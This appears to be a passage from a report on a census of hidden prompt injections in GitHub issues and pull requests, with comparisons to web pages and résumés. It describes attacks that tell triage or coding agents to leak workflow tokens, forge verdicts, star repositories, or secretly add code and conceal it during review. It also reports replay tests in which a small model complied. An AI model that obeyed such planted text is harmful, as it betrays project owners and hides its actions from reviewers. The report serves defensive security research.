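Manual review changed the attack count more than any other step. Only 32 of the 1,019 items labeled "attack" before the review were real attacks. That is about 30 false alarms for each real attack, which is a problem for anyone who wants to block hidden instructions automatically. The review also found 11 attacks among items with milder labels. Nobody read the items that the models had thrown out earlier, so the census may have missed some attacks.

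### Most hidden text was not hostile

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. By this definition, a project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
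|---|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that the AI reviewer comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A note telling agents to leave part of a form to a person |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% | A request for a triage agent's access token |

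In one project in the largest group, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent that posted first gets the task. Coordination markers like these accounted for most of the growth in hidden text. Between June and September 2026, they rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, while findings of all kinds rose from 7.0 to 15.4. Attacks showed no clear trend.

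Some harmless uses still make a reviewer's work harder. About 11% of the steering texts were plans that the writer addressed to an AI agent and deliberately hid from people. A pull request to pandas-stubs, a companion to the data analysis library pandas, contained a full hidden plan for splitting the change into five parts. The plan was benign, but a team used to such plans has less reason to be suspicious of the next hidden comment.

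### The 43 attacks

The 43 attacks in 142.7 million items amount to about one in 3.3 million. One account was responsible for 11 of them, posting the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories on a single day in June. If those count as one attack, the rate falls to one in 4.3 million.

Both rates are averages over all of GitHub, including many projects that have no AI agent to attack. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic, most of which had adopted AI triage early and publicly. A well-known project with a triage agent therefore faces a much higher risk than the averages suggest.

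Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, such as the access token of the agent's workflow. Sixteen tried to make the agent do a side task for the attacker. These include the 11 bait issues, which told any agent that picked up the task to first star the account's repositories and follow the account. The remaining eight tried to control the agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that someone had already checked the issue and that the agent should let it through.

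Of the 24 attacks that addressed a particular agent, 17 targeted a triage agent. Nine attacks included the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attacker must have read those files.

One of these was a July 2026 bug report about Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A maintainer reading the page would have seen a plausible report of a crash when a user's key contains special characters. A hidden comment told the agent that checks new issues for duplicates that it was in a maintenance mode and should copy the workflow's access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. It also told the agent to disguise the token first, which would have defeated GitHub's automatic masking of secrets.

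Another attack targeted a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One user's request for a new command included hidden instructions for the agent to make the command also give this user a million points, and to keep this secret during review, disguising the name in the code if necessary. Only game points were at stake, but the attack resembles the invented case of Ana and Ben more closely than any other in the census. The payload would have reached the owner as code, from an agent instructed not to mention it. Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the agent wrote it.

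The attackers rarely used new accounts. Among the accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, so some of the attackers may have been hunting for bug bounties. Bargury suspects this of the person who attacked Cline.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some of them more than seven months old. Eight had disappeared. The attacker's own account had removed seven of these, all bait issues, and Microsoft's Wassette project was the only target that had deleted the attack. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but closed issues keep their text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

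### Approval markers that anyone can type

Nakibly and Babo found that 47 of the coordination markers, in ten projects, record an approval, a change that is ready to merge, or a bypassed check. An agent or script elsewhere in the project reads such a marker and may act on it.

GitHub ties a pull request approval made with its review button to the approver's account. A hidden marker is only text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can copy it from the source and post an identical one. Whether the copy would work depends on whether the program reading it also checks who posted it. GitHub makes that check possible by labelling each commenter's relationship to the project, such as owner, member or none.

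Nakibly and Babo didn't examine the programs for such a check or test whether any would obey a forged marker. They also found no attack that copied a marker a project actually used. The closest was a fake note to the triage agent of Microsoft's agent-framework project, in a format the attacker invented. They recommend that projects use a visible label or check status for anything that grants permission, because only maintainers can set those.

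### Why the count is too low, and why it is not a count of damage

The census includes only text hidden from a person viewing the page, so it leaves out visible payloads such as the issue title used to attack Cline's triage agent. The researchers could search for signs of concealment, whereas a visible instruction to an agent looks much like the millions of ordinary requests around it.

Commit messages, source code and agents' instruction files are also outside the count, although instruction files were the most successful route in *GitInject*.

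The detector also looked only for HTML comments in issues, pull requests and comments, so it would have missed the text that Trail of Bits hid in a different element. Nakibly and Babo think they missed little as a result. They searched the README files (front pages) of the two million most-starred projects for four hiding methods, and 105 of the 107 projects with findings used HTML comments. Only one used invisible Unicode, the method in several of the researchers' demonstrations. But maintainers write README files, and an outsider trying to get past a filter has more reason to choose an unusual method.

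Attacks in README files target visitors. The search found two distinct ones, each also present in a second copy of the project. One told coding agents to run a long download and training sequence without asking the user to confirm any step.

The census also counts only attempts, so it doesn't measure damage. To find out whether an agent followed the instructions, an investigator would need the workflow's logs or access to the attacker's server. At least one attempt partly worked. In the copied documentation project that Microsoft described, a planted issue led the bot to add malicious code to a page, although visitors would have been at risk only after somebody merged the change.

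### Replaying the attacks on five models

To estimate whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo tried them offline. They gave each issue or pull request to a model with a short description of the targeted agent's job, such as labelling issues. The model could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but these tools were mocks, so the researchers recorded each request without carrying it out. They tested three Claude models from Anthropic and two GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI, with and without the HTML comments, for 430 runs in total.

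A model counted as complying only if it took the planted action when the hidden text was present and did not take it when the text was removed. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models tested, complied with eight of the 43 attacks (19%), seven fully and one partly. The other four models never complied.

Luna followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, but none of the side jobs. Seven of the eight successes were against triage agents. These agents routinely add labels, while stealing a token requires an unusual command, so a forged verdict may look more like part of the job. Developers have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue, so the most vulnerable model in the test is also a likely choice for triage.

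The stronger models often resisted by returning no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 22 of 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. This protects the secrets but leaves the issue unlabelled, so an attacker could use hidden text just to stop an agent from working. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, returned an answer in all but one run and pointed out the injection in 12.

The experiment may understate the danger. Each model responded to each attack only once, so the test would usually miss an attack that works one time in five. The researchers also judged longer attacks by their first step. An agent asked to add a command to a game bot would probably start by reading the code, so its first response may not show whether it would later have written the secret reward. The tested models were also the newest available, while projects may run older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which followed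 the instructions in Khan's planted titles.

Real deployments may also be safer than the replay, because the researchers wrote their own short instructions for each agent and the attacked projects may have additional defences.

### What happens when hidden text is removed

With the HTML comments removed, no model carried out any of the 43 attacks. This was almost guaranteed, because the detector had collected only payloads in HTML comments. The result confirms that the filter would have stopped these attacks, but the test did not cover attacks hidden in other ways or written in plain view.

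GitHub already uses such a filter for its Copilot cloud agent, as Microsoft's training material confirms, and Trail of Bits bypassed it. Attackers who know about a filter can avoid it, so filtering would probably work less well against future attacks than against those in the census, most of which were written without a filter in mind.

Removing all hidden comments would also break legitimate uses. The census contains about 52 other findings for each attack, including task claims that stop two agents from doing the same work, language settings for AI reviewers, and notes reserving part of a form for a person. A project that relies on these would have to move them elsewhere before turning on the filter.

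Nakibly and Babo suggest filtering by author, so that an agent receives hidden text only from the project's own members and bots. This would have stopped nearly all the attacks on maintainers' agents, since almost all came from accounts with no link to the project. It would not protect a visitor's agent from a hostile project owner, whose hidden text the filter would let through. The filter would also need an exception for the hidden guidance in a project's forms, because that text arrives in items that outsiders post. The researchers advise projects to list the hidden text they use and investigate anything that doesn't match.

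### The open web and job applications

Similar counts exist for web pages and résumés. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 typical phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections, about 10 per million addresses, compared with 16 per million items on GitHub.

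Nakibly and Babo give the web figure as 13 per million, but that includes about 3,300 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found outside the 1.2 billion addresses, through targeted searches of two other services. Even without these, the web figure is only roughly comparable with GitHub's, because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording and a search for hidden text misses visible instructions.

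The purposes of the injections differed more than their rates. Site operators had written about 80% of the injections in the web archive, and the most common template told AI systems to return random numbers. Many others claimed copyright, protected personal information or tried to identify bots. Only 13 of all the web injections, including those from the targeted searches, tried to extract data, compared with 19 on GitHub among about an eighth as many items. This is probably because a GitHub agent often holds a valuable token, while a program that collects web pages usually has little worth stealing.

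Google separately scanned the same archive and found mostly unsophisticated attempts and pranks, but the number of malicious attempts it found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of their injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing them, a simpler task than the one in the GitHub replay. Small models were again the most vulnerable. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when software had reduced the page to plain text, against 1.1% when they received the HTML. Plain text lacks the markup that shows a passage was hidden, so a planted sentence looks like any other. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

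Résumés appear to have a far higher rate. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. They call this a lower bound, but in their own checks about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, so the true share could also be slightly below 1%.

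More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, such as extra skills in white lettering, and no instructions. Hidden keywords can work on an ordinary keyword search as well as on a language model, and applicants were already using them in 2019, before language models were common in hiring. Only about 140 of all the résumés, or one in 1,400, would count as indirect prompt injection under the definition used for the GitHub cases. That is still a much higher rate than on GitHub or the web, probably because every applicant has something to gain from the system that reads the document.

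Hidden text became more common in résumés in 2024, reaching about 1.2% of those in the longer-running of the two datasets, then fell back to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants had become more worried about being caught. The data did not include hiring decisions, so the study cannot show whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.
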